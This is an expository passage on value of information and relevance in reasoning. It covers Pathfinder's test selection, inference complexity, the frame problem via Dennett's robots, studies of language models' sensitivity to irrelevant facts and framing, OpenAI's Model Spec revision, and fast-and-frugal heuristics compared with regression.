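This procedure assumes that the pathologist will make a diagnosis after one more finding, which can make the program stop too soon. Suppose a patient has a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease and otherwise has mononucleosis. Treating the patient for Hodgkin's gains 100 if they have it and loses 100 if they don't, so a doctor should treat only if the probability is above 0.5. Two independent tests are available, each positive in 80% of Hodgkin's patients and 20% of the others. One positive result raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, which is still too low to justify treatment, so each test alone is worth nothing. But two positive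 results raise the odds to 16:9. The pair of tests is worth

0.1 × 0.64 × 100 − 0.9 × 0.04 × 100 = 2.8

If each test costs 1, the patient should have both, but a program that considers one test at a time will recommend neither.

Considering every plan would avoid this, but with n findings left there are more than 2ⁿ plans. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (1991), Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton propose a compromise. If no single test is worth its cost, the program ranks the tests by net value and evaluates the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any of these sets is worth its cost, the program recommends the first test in the ranking and repeats the calculation after the result.

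Evaluating a large set of tests is difficult because m yes-or-no tests have 2ᵐ combinations of results. The method uses Good's weights of evidence, which can be added together when the tests are independent given the disease. The sum of many independent quantities roughly follows a bell curve, so the program only has to add up the means and variances of the weights to estimate the probability that the total will be high enough to justify treatment.

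For ten tests like those above, the bell curve gives a 0.960 probability of treating a patient who has Hodgkin's disease, and the exact figure is 0.967. For a patient who doesn't have it, the curve gives 0.001 and the exact figure is 0.006. The estimated value of the ten tests before costs is 9.5, and the true value is 9.1. The approximation is close enough for many decisions, but the error in the smaller probability would matter if treating a healthy patient were much worse.

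Considering one test at a time may be good enough in practice. An earlier program for congenital heart disease lost little accuracy by doing so, and Nathwani was almost always impressed by the findings that Pathfinder recommended.

### The cost of computing

A network that an expert can write down in 80 hours may still be slow to use. For most findings, Pathfinder updated its probabilities in less than a second. For some findings in one large group of connected variables, it took almost 20 minutes, because it added up the probabilities of every combination of the other findings in the group.

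Rearranging the sum often saves most of this work. Suppose that x influences y, and y influences z. The probability of z is

Σ P(z | y) × P(y | x) × P(x), summed over x and y

but the program can first work out the probability of each y by summing over x, and then forget about x. In a chain of 30 yes-or-no variables, adding up all the combinations involves about a billion terms, while working along the chain takes about 120 multiplications. The shortcut works less well when many variables are entangled. A quantity called *treewidth* measures this entanglement. It is 1 for a chain, and it is higher the more variables an algorithm has to consider together.

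In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*. A fast method that worked on every network would also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. One can show this with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a set of conditions, each involving three of the variables. A network can represent each variable as a coin toss and include a final node that is true exactly when all the conditions hold. The probability that this node is true is above zero only if a solution exists. One can also calculate the number of solutions from the exact probability, which is harder than deciding whether there are any.

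Networks with low treewidth avoid this difficulty because known algorithms can handle them in time proportional to their size. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) argued that low treewidth is also necessary for any efficient algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks. Their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, a result Lance Fortnow discussed in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

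The 2010 proof is still valid, but it no longer supports its conclusion, because its assumption is false. Networks with high treewidth might have faster algorithms than researchers had thought possible. Cooper's result still holds because it never relied on that assumption, and the fast algorithms for networks with low treewidth still work. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) also gives reasons, based on a separate conjecture, to think that exact inference needs memory that grows exponentially with treewidth.

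The refutation doesn't by itself provide a faster way to run a program like Pathfinder. It concerns whether a solution to 3-SAT exists, whereas exact inference amounts to counting solutions. An algorithm that refutes the hypothesis could also still be far too slow. For example, one that took 2 to the power of √n steps would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 variables, which is the number of combinations of 100 yes-or-no findings. Somebody building a diagnostic network today therefore still has good reason to leave out weak dependencies, even when the expert knows about them.

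## Dennett's robot and language models: telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones

Because Pathfinder covers a single field, Nathwani could list in advance the findings that might matter and build the network by hand. A robot that has to look after itself has no such list, since almost any fact about its surroundings may bear on some task. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this difficulty with three imaginary robots in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984).

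### Three robots and a time bomb

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 finds the key and pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its memory but never works out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along.

The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. It is proving that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels when the bomb explodes. The third robot, R2D1, labels each implication relevant or irrelevant and puts the irrelevant ones on a list of things to ignore. The list has thousands of entries, and R2D1 is still adding to it when the bomb goes off.

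R1 plainly violates the total evidence requirement, because it fails to use a relevant fact it already has. R1D1 would reach that fact eventually, but not in time. Labeling implications doesn't help R2D1, because it has to examine each one before labeling it. Suppose a robot stores a million facts and checks one every millisecond. It can check them all in about 17 minutes. But the danger follows only from two facts together, that the bomb is on the wagon and that things on a wagon move with it. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, and checking those at the same rate would take nearly 16 years.

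Accurate probabilities wouldn't help the robot either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the probability of every effect of its actions. It assigns 0.7864 to the wheels making an audible noise, 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon. The last figure means the plan will almost certainly fail, but R1D1 still has to find it among all the others. Dennett concludes that the robot's trouble is not the problem of induction, which is about what to believe on the evidence. A robot could believe exactly what its evidence supports and still not retrieve the belief it needs in time.

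### Writing down what stays the same

The name "frame problem" comes from a narrower difficulty. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that a strategy will achieve its goal. Such a program needs information about what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged.

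In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Frame Problem*, Murray Shanahan explains why this is awkward. His example has two rules: after somebody paints an object a new colour, it has that colour, and after somebody moves an object to a new position, it is in that position.

Suppose somebody paints a red chair blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue chair in the garden. But the rules for painting and moving imply only that the chair is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving a chair changes its colour. The programmer has to add two *frame axioms*, which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position.

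With M actions and N properties, a programmer needs almost M × N frame axioms, because most actions leave most properties unchanged. With 100 actions that each change three of 500 properties, the programmer writes 300 rules about what changes and 49,700 about what doesn't. Every new property can add another 100 rules. A general rule that blue things stay blue fails because people sometimes paint them red. Dennett mentions an early robot, Shakey, that handled its frame axioms by brute force, but only because its world was so simple.

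A better solution is to assume by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it changes it. This default rule can replace all 49,700 frame axioms, but classical logic can't express it. In classical logic, as in the example of the sodium salt, extra premises never remove a conclusion. But somebody who uses the default rule to conclude that a chair's colour stayed the same when it was moved has to withdraw that conclusion on learning that the chair was moved into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed *non-monotonic* logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. McCarthy's version, *circumscription*, roughly assumes that nothing abnormal happens beyond what the known facts require.

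Defaults also caused problems. In the Yale shooting problem, published in 1987, somebody loads a gun and later fires it at Fred. In the obvious story, the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. In another, Fred stays alive by default and the gun has somehow become unloaded. Each story breaks the default once, so a logic that only minimizes such exceptions cannot rule out either one. Researchers have since found several solutions. A full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, continuous change and indirect effects, but Shanahan considers the narrow problem "more-or-less solved".

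R1 failed because it did not account for the indirect effects of its action. Some early planning programs were built on the assumption that an action changes only what its definition mentions. Dennett points out that if such a program planned a midnight snack and carried the plate to the table, it would predict that the turkey on the plate would stay in the kitchen. A programmer can add a rule about things on plates, as Uber's engineers added a goal for pedestrians after the Tempe crash, but the next case will need another rule.

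John McCarthy read a draft of Dennett's essay and responded in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985). He proposed keeping the term "frame problem" for the narrow version, which he thought non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved, and finding another name for the general one. He liked "prediction problem", which Drew McDermott used. Dennett had written that a walking encyclopedia would walk over a cliff despite all the information it contained about cliffs and gravity. McCarthy replied that an encyclopedia wouldn't even walk, because it has no mechanism for getting from facts to actions.

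McCarthy added that most existing programs worked, when they did, because their builders had debugged the particular facts they put in. A program that had drawn only true conclusions might start to draw false ones if somebody gave it more true facts. Good's theorem doesn't apply to such a program, because the theorem assumes that the reasoner uses new evidence correctly.

### Can anything be relevant to anything?

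Dennett kept the name "frame problem" for the wider problem of how a reasoner finds the relevant facts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this problem ruled out the idea that human reasoning is a kind of computation. He argued that any belief can be relevant to any other, given suitable background beliefs. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, gives an example. The result of tonight's football game seems irrelevant to whether there is beer in your friend's fridge, unless your friend's favourite team was playing and your friend drinks too much whenever it wins.

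Fodor argued that a computer responds only to the form of each symbol it handles, but a belief's relevance depends on how it relates to all the others. The only guaranteed way to assess relevance is to consult every belief, which takes far too long. People still judge relevance quickly and fairly well, so he concluded that they must do it some other way.

Fodor also attacked the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so that switching on the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. Shanahan replies that logic can represent this change concisely, but accepts that the assumption is reasonable only with a sensible choice of properties. Suppes similarly worried that statistics begins only after somebody has chosen the variables.

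Another philosopher, Hubert Dreyfus, objected to the hope that storing enough facts in a machine would give it common sense. He thought millions more facts would only give a robot more to sort, because what is relevant depends on the context. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is now clear. A programmer could write rules for each context, but the robot would have to recognise the context from certain features, and would need a broader context to tell which features count. Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts".

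The best-known attempt to store them anyway is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* calls its results "rather unimpressive" given the huge resources put into it. This supports Dreyfus, although one disappointing project can't show that every other way of organising the facts would fail. The regress may also stop early. A bucket and a sponge might be enough to trigger the rules for cleaning without further reasoning, though this would occasionally lead to a mistake.

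Chow agrees with Fodor that only a check of all one's beliefs would guarantee that nothing relevant is missing, but he denies that people ever do this. They often miss things, as the MBA students did when they listed their objectives. Fodor was therefore trying to explain an ability that people don't have.

Limiting the search does not by itself explain why people do as well as they do. Anyone could decide to consider only the top three items on a shopping list, but this would rarely help. Chow's explanation is that human memory is organised so that a short search usually turns up something useful. He compares it to a large bookcase. Someone looking for a Sherlock Holmes novel will find it quickly if the books are ordered by author, but no search method works well if they are in random order.

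This is a good reply to Fodor because it drops the demand for a guarantee. It leaves much of the puzzle unsolved, though, since Chow admits that researchers struggle to explain how memory becomes so well organised. He also thinks that people may reasonably aim at a higher standard in science and other high-stakes reasoning, even if they can't fully reach it. The total evidence requirement makes sense as a standard of this kind. For example, a judge can go through the whole file, even though nobody can expect the judge to consult every belief he or she holds.

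### Giving a machine the facts in words

A language model is a program that developers train to predict text from vast numbers of examples, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. A user can ask one about the battery by describing the room, the wagon and the bomb, and nobody has to list properties or write frame axioms. McCarthy had pointed out that someone who tells a robot a relevant fact, unlike someone who redesigns it, needn't understand much about how it works. Savage's cook could likewise mention his guests to a language model in one sentence, without drawing up a new table.

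The model also avoids R2D1's delay. It breaks the text into short pieces called *tokens*, and a step called *attention* compares each token with the earlier ones to determine how much each of those should influence the result. A text of a million tokens contains 500 billion pairs, the same number that would have taken the robot almost 16 years. But computer chips can make huge numbers of these comparisons at once, and some models use shortcuts that skip many of them.

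The speed doesn't ensure that the model gives each fact the right weight. In Pathfinder, a doctor could look up the probability that Nathwani had assigned to a finding. A language model's weights come from training and are much harder to interpret. A model also can't read facts that nobody has written down, so if the cook never mentions his guests, it can at best ask whether anyone is coming to breakfast.

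Carnap's definition of irrelevance suggests testing a model by adding irrelevant information to a question and seeing whether its answer changes. This test doesn't require knowing the right answer. Rewording a question without changing the facts shouldn't change the answer either. Researchers have run both kinds of test, and some have asked models directly which facts matter.

### A route to the library

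In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) asked 13 models to act as a city guide helping someone get to the library. The prompt listed ten facts about the city, including a broken-down car, a building that might collapse, train delays, free ice cream at a shopping centre and mimosa in flower. Each model had to decide which facts affected the route and which it could ignore. The prompt then added that the path near a café was closed and that the user wanted to take a train to a museum afterwards, which made the café and the train delays relevant.

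Each model answered five times. GPT-4o graded every answer from 0 to 10 on six criteria, including whether it chose the relevant information, adapted to the new facts and explained the decision clearly.

| Model | Average score out of 60 |
|---|---|
| o3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 |
| Phi-3 mini, compressed | 19.0 |
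| TinyLlama, versions 0.2 and 1.0 | 10.0 each |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.8 |
| Phi-1 | 0.0 |

Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the abilities needed to give stable, meaningful answers to the frame problem. The best models could sort ten everyday facts by relevance, which is more than R2D1 managed. But ten is very few, and the prompt told the models that some of the facts might be irrelevant. The prompt also gave no map, so the answers could not be checked against a correct route. GPT-4o was the only grader and graded its own answers as well as the other models', though it did not see the models' names. Some of the lowest scores went to models that gave no answer, which shows little about how they judge relevance. All 13 models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the method.

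### The same facts in different words

In Wang and Zhang (2026), *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, 82 models took part in an imaginary vote between two options, A and B. Everyone who chooses A survives, and those who choose B die only if fewer than half of the voters choose B. The first version of the prompt describes the vote from one voter's point of view and stresses that A is safe. The second describes what happens to everyone if most people choose A or if most choose B.

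The models chose B in 4.3% of 1,640 trials with the first version and in 68.8% of 1,640 trials with the second. The size of the change varied between families of models:

| Family | Chose B, first version | Chose B, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 0% | 85% |
| Claude | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 9% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 35% |

Choosing B isn't necessarily a mistake, since a voter might accept some risk to protect the others who choose it. But a model that chooses B for this reason in one version should also choose it in the other.

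The two versions aren't quite logically equivalent, although Wang and Zhang say they are, because the second doesn't cover an exact tie. The first also states outright that people who choose A will survive, whereas a reader of the second has to infer it, so some models may have failed to notice that A was safe. The results fit this explanation. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering chose B in 0.3% of trials with the first version and 25.4% with the second, while the others went from 5.4% to 81.1%. The researchers didn't assign reasoning at random, so other differences between the models may have contributed, but the 25-point increase among the models that wrote out their reasoning is still too large to ignore.

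In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested rewording on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, contains about 24,000 choices between two options, drawn from moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They rewrote each case to emphasise different values, to stress short-term or long-term consequences, or to make one option more vivid. As a control, they also wrote neutral paraphrases of the cases. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed, with the figure for neutral paraphrases in brackets.

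| What the rewriting changed | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values emphasised | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) |
| Time horizon | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) |
| Vividness | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) |

The paper gives an overall rate of 28.6%, the same as its figure for Llama. The rates for Mistral and Qwen are 21.9% and 32.3%. Much of this instability is unrelated to slant, because a plain paraphrase changed 11% to 23% of the decisions. Vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase, whereas emphasising different values added 15 to 26 percentage points.

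These rates don't show how often ordinary differences in wording would change a decision, because the researchers slanted the cases towards the option the model had not chosen. The rewording also sometimes changed the facts. In one of the paper's examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". The second description leaves out a reason to remove the post, so changing the decision could be sensible.

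The main experiments used small models, but larger commercial ones were also affected. GPT-4o-mini was more stable than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but both changed more than 60% of their decisions in one set of medical emergencies when the time horizon changed.

Telling the small models to judge objectively raised the rates to between 51% and 53%. With two options, a model would change about half its decisions if its second answer had nothing to do with its first. The instruction may therefore have made the models' answers less consistent overall, rather than more sensitive to slant.

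Hwang and colleagues had more success by changing the models' internal calculations. They told the model to rely on its core values, strengthened an internal pattern associated with those values and removed patterns associated with urgency and vividness. This reduced the rates to 13.2% for Llama, 18.2% for Mistral and 21.1% for Qwen. The improvement is substantial, but a stable answer isn't necessarily a good one. For example, a doctor who gave every patient with a sound heart a 0.93 chance of recovery would be consistent but wrong about Jones.

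### Irrelevant and outdated text

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research showing that irrelevant information can derail a model's reasoning. The order of the facts also affects the answer, and early information can have too much influence. Models are much more prone than people to *proactive interference*, in which earlier information gets in the way of a later update. If a patient's notes record six blood pressure readings and a doctor asks for the latest, a model may return an earlier one, even though the latest reading screens off the others, making them irrelevant to the question.

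One explanation in the survey is that attention spreads too thinly. In the standard design, each token gets a score, and the model turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of token i = e^(score of i) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the tokens

Suppose one relevant token has a score of 5 and every irrelevant token has a score of 0. Among 99 irrelevant tokens, the relevant one gets 60% of the weight. Among 9,999, it gets only 1.5%, even though each irrelevant token gets less than 0.01%. Training can counteract this by widening the gap between the scores. With a score of 10, the relevant token would get 69% of the weight even among 9,999 others. Real models repeat the step many times with different scores, so the example shows how extra text can do harm, but not how much it does in a particular model.

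Song and colleagues trace the failures to the models' design and training, which suggests that the failures won't disappear easily. But much of the evidence comes from models that have since been surpassed. The study they cite on irrelevant information dates from 2023, and the newer models they discuss include GPT-4o and o1-mini. The survey is therefore better evidence of how models can fail than of how often the best models fail at the end of 2026.

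Free evidence may therefore worsen a language model's answers if the model doesn't use it correctly. Giving a model a whole file when three pages would do saves the work of choosing the pages, but the rest of the file may distract it. Choosing the pages risks leaving out relevant evidence, which in Busetto's case might have included the fingermark.

### From detailed guidance to five values

Companies that build language models also have to decide how much to spell out in advance. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good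 judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style but kept firm safety boundaries and an order of authority for resolving conflicting instructions. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A new part of the Model Spec covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

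A model needs little judgment to follow a rule about the length of answers. Care, which in the Spec includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, can apply to cases that nobody foresaw, but the model has to work out which circumstances matter. The revision therefore shifts some judgments of relevance from the people who write the Spec to the model. That is reasonable if models judge relevance well, but the experiments on wording give some grounds for doubt, because a model that changes its decision when somebody rewords the case may also apply the value of care inconsistently. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring new ways of training them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters.

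The change may be smaller than it looks, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If every consideration in an example favours the same response, a model can get the answer right even if it gives most of those considerations the wrong weight.

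## Comparing city populations: when fewer cues predict better

Extra facts can also worsen the predictions of methods far simpler than a language model. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) showed this in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* by testing methods for predicting which of two German cities has more inhabitants. For each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 people, they collected nine yes-or-no facts, or *cues*, such as whether the city had a football team in the top league. They compared methods that use every cue with a rule that bases each answer on only one. Psychologists call such rules *fast and frugal heuristics* because people can apply them quickly and with little information.

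### Taking the best cue

A cue's *validity* is how often it points to the larger city, counting only the pairs in which one city has the feature and the other doesn't. Football separates 30% of the pairs, and in 87% of those the city with the team is larger, so its validity is 0.87. These are the cues in order of validity, with their values for Hamburg and Cologne:

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
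|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | No | No |
| Once an exposition site | 0.91 | Yes | Yes |
| Top-league football team | 0.87 | Yes | Yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | Yes | No |
| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| University | 0.71 | Yes | Yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | No | No |
| In former East Germany | 0.51 | No | No |

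The rule, called *take the best*, has four steps:

1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose it. If you have heard of neither, guess.
2. If you have heard of both, recall the most valid cue for each.
3. If you know that one city has the feature, and don't know that the other has it too, choose the first city and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next cue, and guess if you run out.

Hamburg and Cologne tie on the first four cues. The fifth favours Hamburg, which is a state capital while Cologne isn't, so the rule picks Hamburg and stops. Hamburg was in fact larger, with about 1.65 million inhabitants to Cologne's roughly 950,000. Somebody who counted features would have had to guess, because each city has five.

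Take the best stops before it reaches the licence plate cue, which favours Cologne. Suppose the two cues are independent once we know which city is larger. The state capital cue gives odds of 0.77 to 0.23 for Hamburg, or 3.35 to 1, and the licence plate cue gives 3 to 1 for Cologne. Together they favour Hamburg by only 1.12 to 1, a probability of 0.53. Take the best therefore makes the same choice as someone who uses all the cues. But a person who stopped at the fifth cue and felt 77% sure would violate the total evidence requirement, and so might accept a bad bet.

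The rule gets Essen and Dortmund wrong. The first cue that separates them is football, which favours Dortmund, although Essen was slightly larger. The only other cue that separates them, the licence plate, favours Essen but is less valid than football, so weighing both cues would have given the same wrong answer.

### Twenty tests on new cases

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated thousands of people who knew different amounts about the cities. Take the best gave the right answer 65.8% of the time on average. *Multiple regression*, a standard statistical method that weights the cues to best fit the known cases, was right 65.7% of the time. Take the best looked up fewer than six facts per pair on average, out of a possible 20.

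That was a remarkable result for such a simple rule, but it wasn't a test of prediction, which requires learning from some cases and applying the lesson to others. The researchers had calculated the cues' validities and the regression weights from the same cities they then asked about.

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran that test in 1999 on 20 sets of data, which covered subjects such as house prices, how long mammals sleep and dropout rates in Chicago high schools. Each method learned from part of the data and then made predictions about the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages:

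| Method | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One cue at a time, in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the cases it was fitted to, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new cases, where both take the best and a method that weighted every cue equally did better. When the researchers asked audiences at their talks to guess the results before announcing them, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take the best to do five to ten percentage points worse than regression.

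The figure of 2.4 cues understates how much information take the best needs. It counts only the cues looked up for each decision, but ranking the cues beforehand required data on all of them. The last row of the table shows that the score falls by six points when the cues are looked up in random order, so the ranking matters. The researchers also reduced every measurement to a yes or no, such as whether a house was larger than the median. Exact measurements might have helped regression more than the other methods.

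### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain the result with a standard formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is the difference between a method's average answer across many samples and the truth. *Variance* is how much its answers change from one sample to the next, and *noise* is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A method with many adjustable numbers can fit almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but it also fits chance patterns in the sample, which raises its variance.

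Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of varying complexity to samples of 30 observations. More complex curves fit the sample more closely, but a fairly simple curve made the best predictions for other days. In an artificial example where they knew the true curve, a curve too simple to match it predicted better than a very flexible curve that could match it.

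The same thing can happen with a single cue. Suppose that cities with a university have on average 20,000 more people than the other cues suggest, and cities without one have 20,000 fewer. Individual cities still typically differ from these averages by 100,000. A forecaster has to estimate the figure of 20,000 from a sample of n cities, half of them with universities. The typical error of this estimate is

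100,000 ÷ √n

With 16 cities, that is 25,000, more than the effect itself. In about one sample in five, having a university would even appear to make a city smaller.

With populations measured in thousands, ignoring universities adds a squared bias of 20² = 400 to the error of each prediction. Using a weight estimated from 16 cities adds a variance of 25² = 625, so ignoring the cue is better even though it is relevant. The two options tie at 25 cities, and with 100 cities the estimate is clearly better because it adds only 100. The noise is 10,000 in every case, so one weak cue makes little difference, but the errors from several such cues add up.

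Ignoring the remaining cues sometimes loses no accuracy, even when their weights are known exactly. If four cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three add up to 7 and can never outweigh the first. A method that adds up all the weights will then always choose the same city as take the best. Like the hiker's less accurate barometer, the later cues never change the choice, though they do change the probability that it is right.

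### Why Good's theorem survives

Gigerenzer and Brighton cite Carnap's rule and Good's argument as examples of the view that more information is always better, which they reject. However, their results don't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that the chooser already has the right probabilities and can use new evidence without using any resources. Someone who knew the true figure was 20,000 would remove the whole error of 400 by taking universities into account, but the forecaster with 16 cities has to estimate that figure.

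The theorem can also cover people who are unsure of a cue's weight, as long as they have probabilities for its possible values and conditionalize on the sample. They would regard a very large estimate from 16 cities as probably due to chance and move only part of the way towards it. Ordinary regression uses the estimate unadjusted, which would be right only for someone who initially thought enormous weights were as likely as small ones, and nobody believes that about universities. Regression fails here because it uses the evidence badly, so its failure is no reason to think the evidence itself is harmful.

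This defence of the theorem is correct, but the forecaster can't use it to decide what to do. With 16 cities, a forecaster who can only trust the estimate or leave the cue out does better to leave it out. The theorem also concerns only what the chooser expects, so a forecaster who was sure beforehand that universities have a huge effect could conditionalize perfectly and still predict worse than one who had never thought of universities.

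Another of Gigerenzer and Goldstein's results looks like a more direct counterexample. Their simulated people had tended to hear of the larger cities, so that when they recognised only one of a pair, it was the larger one 80% of the time. Imagine a person who has heard of half the cities and knows nothing else about them. In about half the pairs she recognises exactly one city, and in the rest she has to guess, so she is right

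0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%

of the time. If somebody then teaches her the names of all the other cities, she recognises both cities in every pair and her score drops to 50%. Real students showed a weaker version of this effect. Americans did slightly better on German cities than on American ones, and Germans did slightly better on American cities.

The lesson lowers her score because it destroys evidence. It makes all the names equally familiar, so she can no longer tell which cities she had picked up from ordinary life. If she had written down the names she knew before the lesson, she could have kept scoring 65%. Savage's remark that a person is free to ignore evidence holds only if the person can still remember what they knew without it.

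### Shrinking the weights instead of dropping the cues

Ignoring a cue and trusting its estimated weight are not the only options. A forecaster can also keep the cue and *shrink* its weight, by multiplying the estimate by a number between 0 and 1. If the forecaster's probabilities for the weight follow a bell curve centred on zero with a typical size of t, conditionalization gives

multiplier = t² ÷ (t² + squared error of the estimate)

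In the university example, with t = 20 and 16 cities, the multiplier is 400 ÷ (400 + 625), or about 0.39. The table shows how much squared error each method adds:

| Cities in the sample | Ignore the cue | Trust the estimate | Shrink the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 400 | 625 | 244 |
| 25 | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| 100 | 400 | 100 | 80 |

Shrinking predicts best in every row. The other two methods are limiting cases of it. As t approaches zero, the forecaster becomes certain in advance that the cue doesn't matter, and the multiplier falls to 0, which drops the cue. As t grows without limit, the multiplier rises to 1, which gives ordinary regression.

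In 2018 Parpart, Jones and Love used this idea in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* to challenge the claim that less information can be better. A *prior* is a person's set of probabilities before seeing the data, and a strong prior is one that data can barely shift. They first considered a model that is given the direction of each cue but not its importance. As the prior gets stronger, the data have less influence on the weights, which shrink towards zero and become more equal. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect which city has the higher total, so a Bayesian with an infinitely strong prior would weight the cues equally and just count them for each city.

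Take the best needs a different prior. When two cues overlap, as a house's living space and its number of bedrooms do, regression adjusts the weight of each to allow for the other. Parpart and colleagues' second model has a prior against such adjustments. When that prior is at full strength, the model evaluates each cue only by how well it predicts on its own, as take the best does when it ranks cues by validity. The model ignores lower-ranked cues only because the researchers added a separate decision rule, which follows whichever cue gives the strongest signal. Their proof is therefore a better explanation of why take the best disregards overlap than of why it stops at one cue.

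They then ran both models on the 20 data sets from 1999, with priors of different strengths. An intermediate strength gave the most accurate predictions in all 20, so the best model kept every cue but gave the data less influence than regression would. For the first model, this held whether it was trained on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. Regression also beat equal weighting in that experiment, because the researchers had given both methods the direction of each cue. Regression probably did poorly in the earlier contest partly because it had to estimate those directions from small samples and sometimes got them wrong.

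The amount of data matters too. In a separate test on house prices, the take-the-best heuristic beat regression after learning from 20 comparisons but lost to it after 100.

This is the best reply to the case for ignoring cues, and it fits the total evidence requirement, since a cue that deserves little weight still deserves some. In practice, though, a forecaster has to choose a strength beforehand, while the researchers tried many and saw afterwards which predicted best. The usual way to choose is to hold back some known cases and see which strength predicts them best, but with only ten comparisons this could easily pick a poor one. Take the best avoids this problem because it has no strength to set. Gigerenzer and Brighton mention shrinkage as another case where adding bias improves predictions, so the two sides disagree less about the statistics than about whether to call this "less is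 more".

### Contests with machine learning

*Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) compared take-the-best with methods more flexible than regression, including a small neural network, a program that builds decision trees and a method that copies the answer from the most similar known case. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that take-the-best matched or beat them all when the methods had learned from up to 40% of the cities. With more cities to learn from, the flexible methods did better.

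Henry Brighton found that the test was flawed because it included the cities the methods had already learned from. This rewarded memorising, particularly when the methods had learned from most of the cities. When he tested them only on new cities, take-the-best performed best at every sample size, and he found that this was typical of the 20 datasets.

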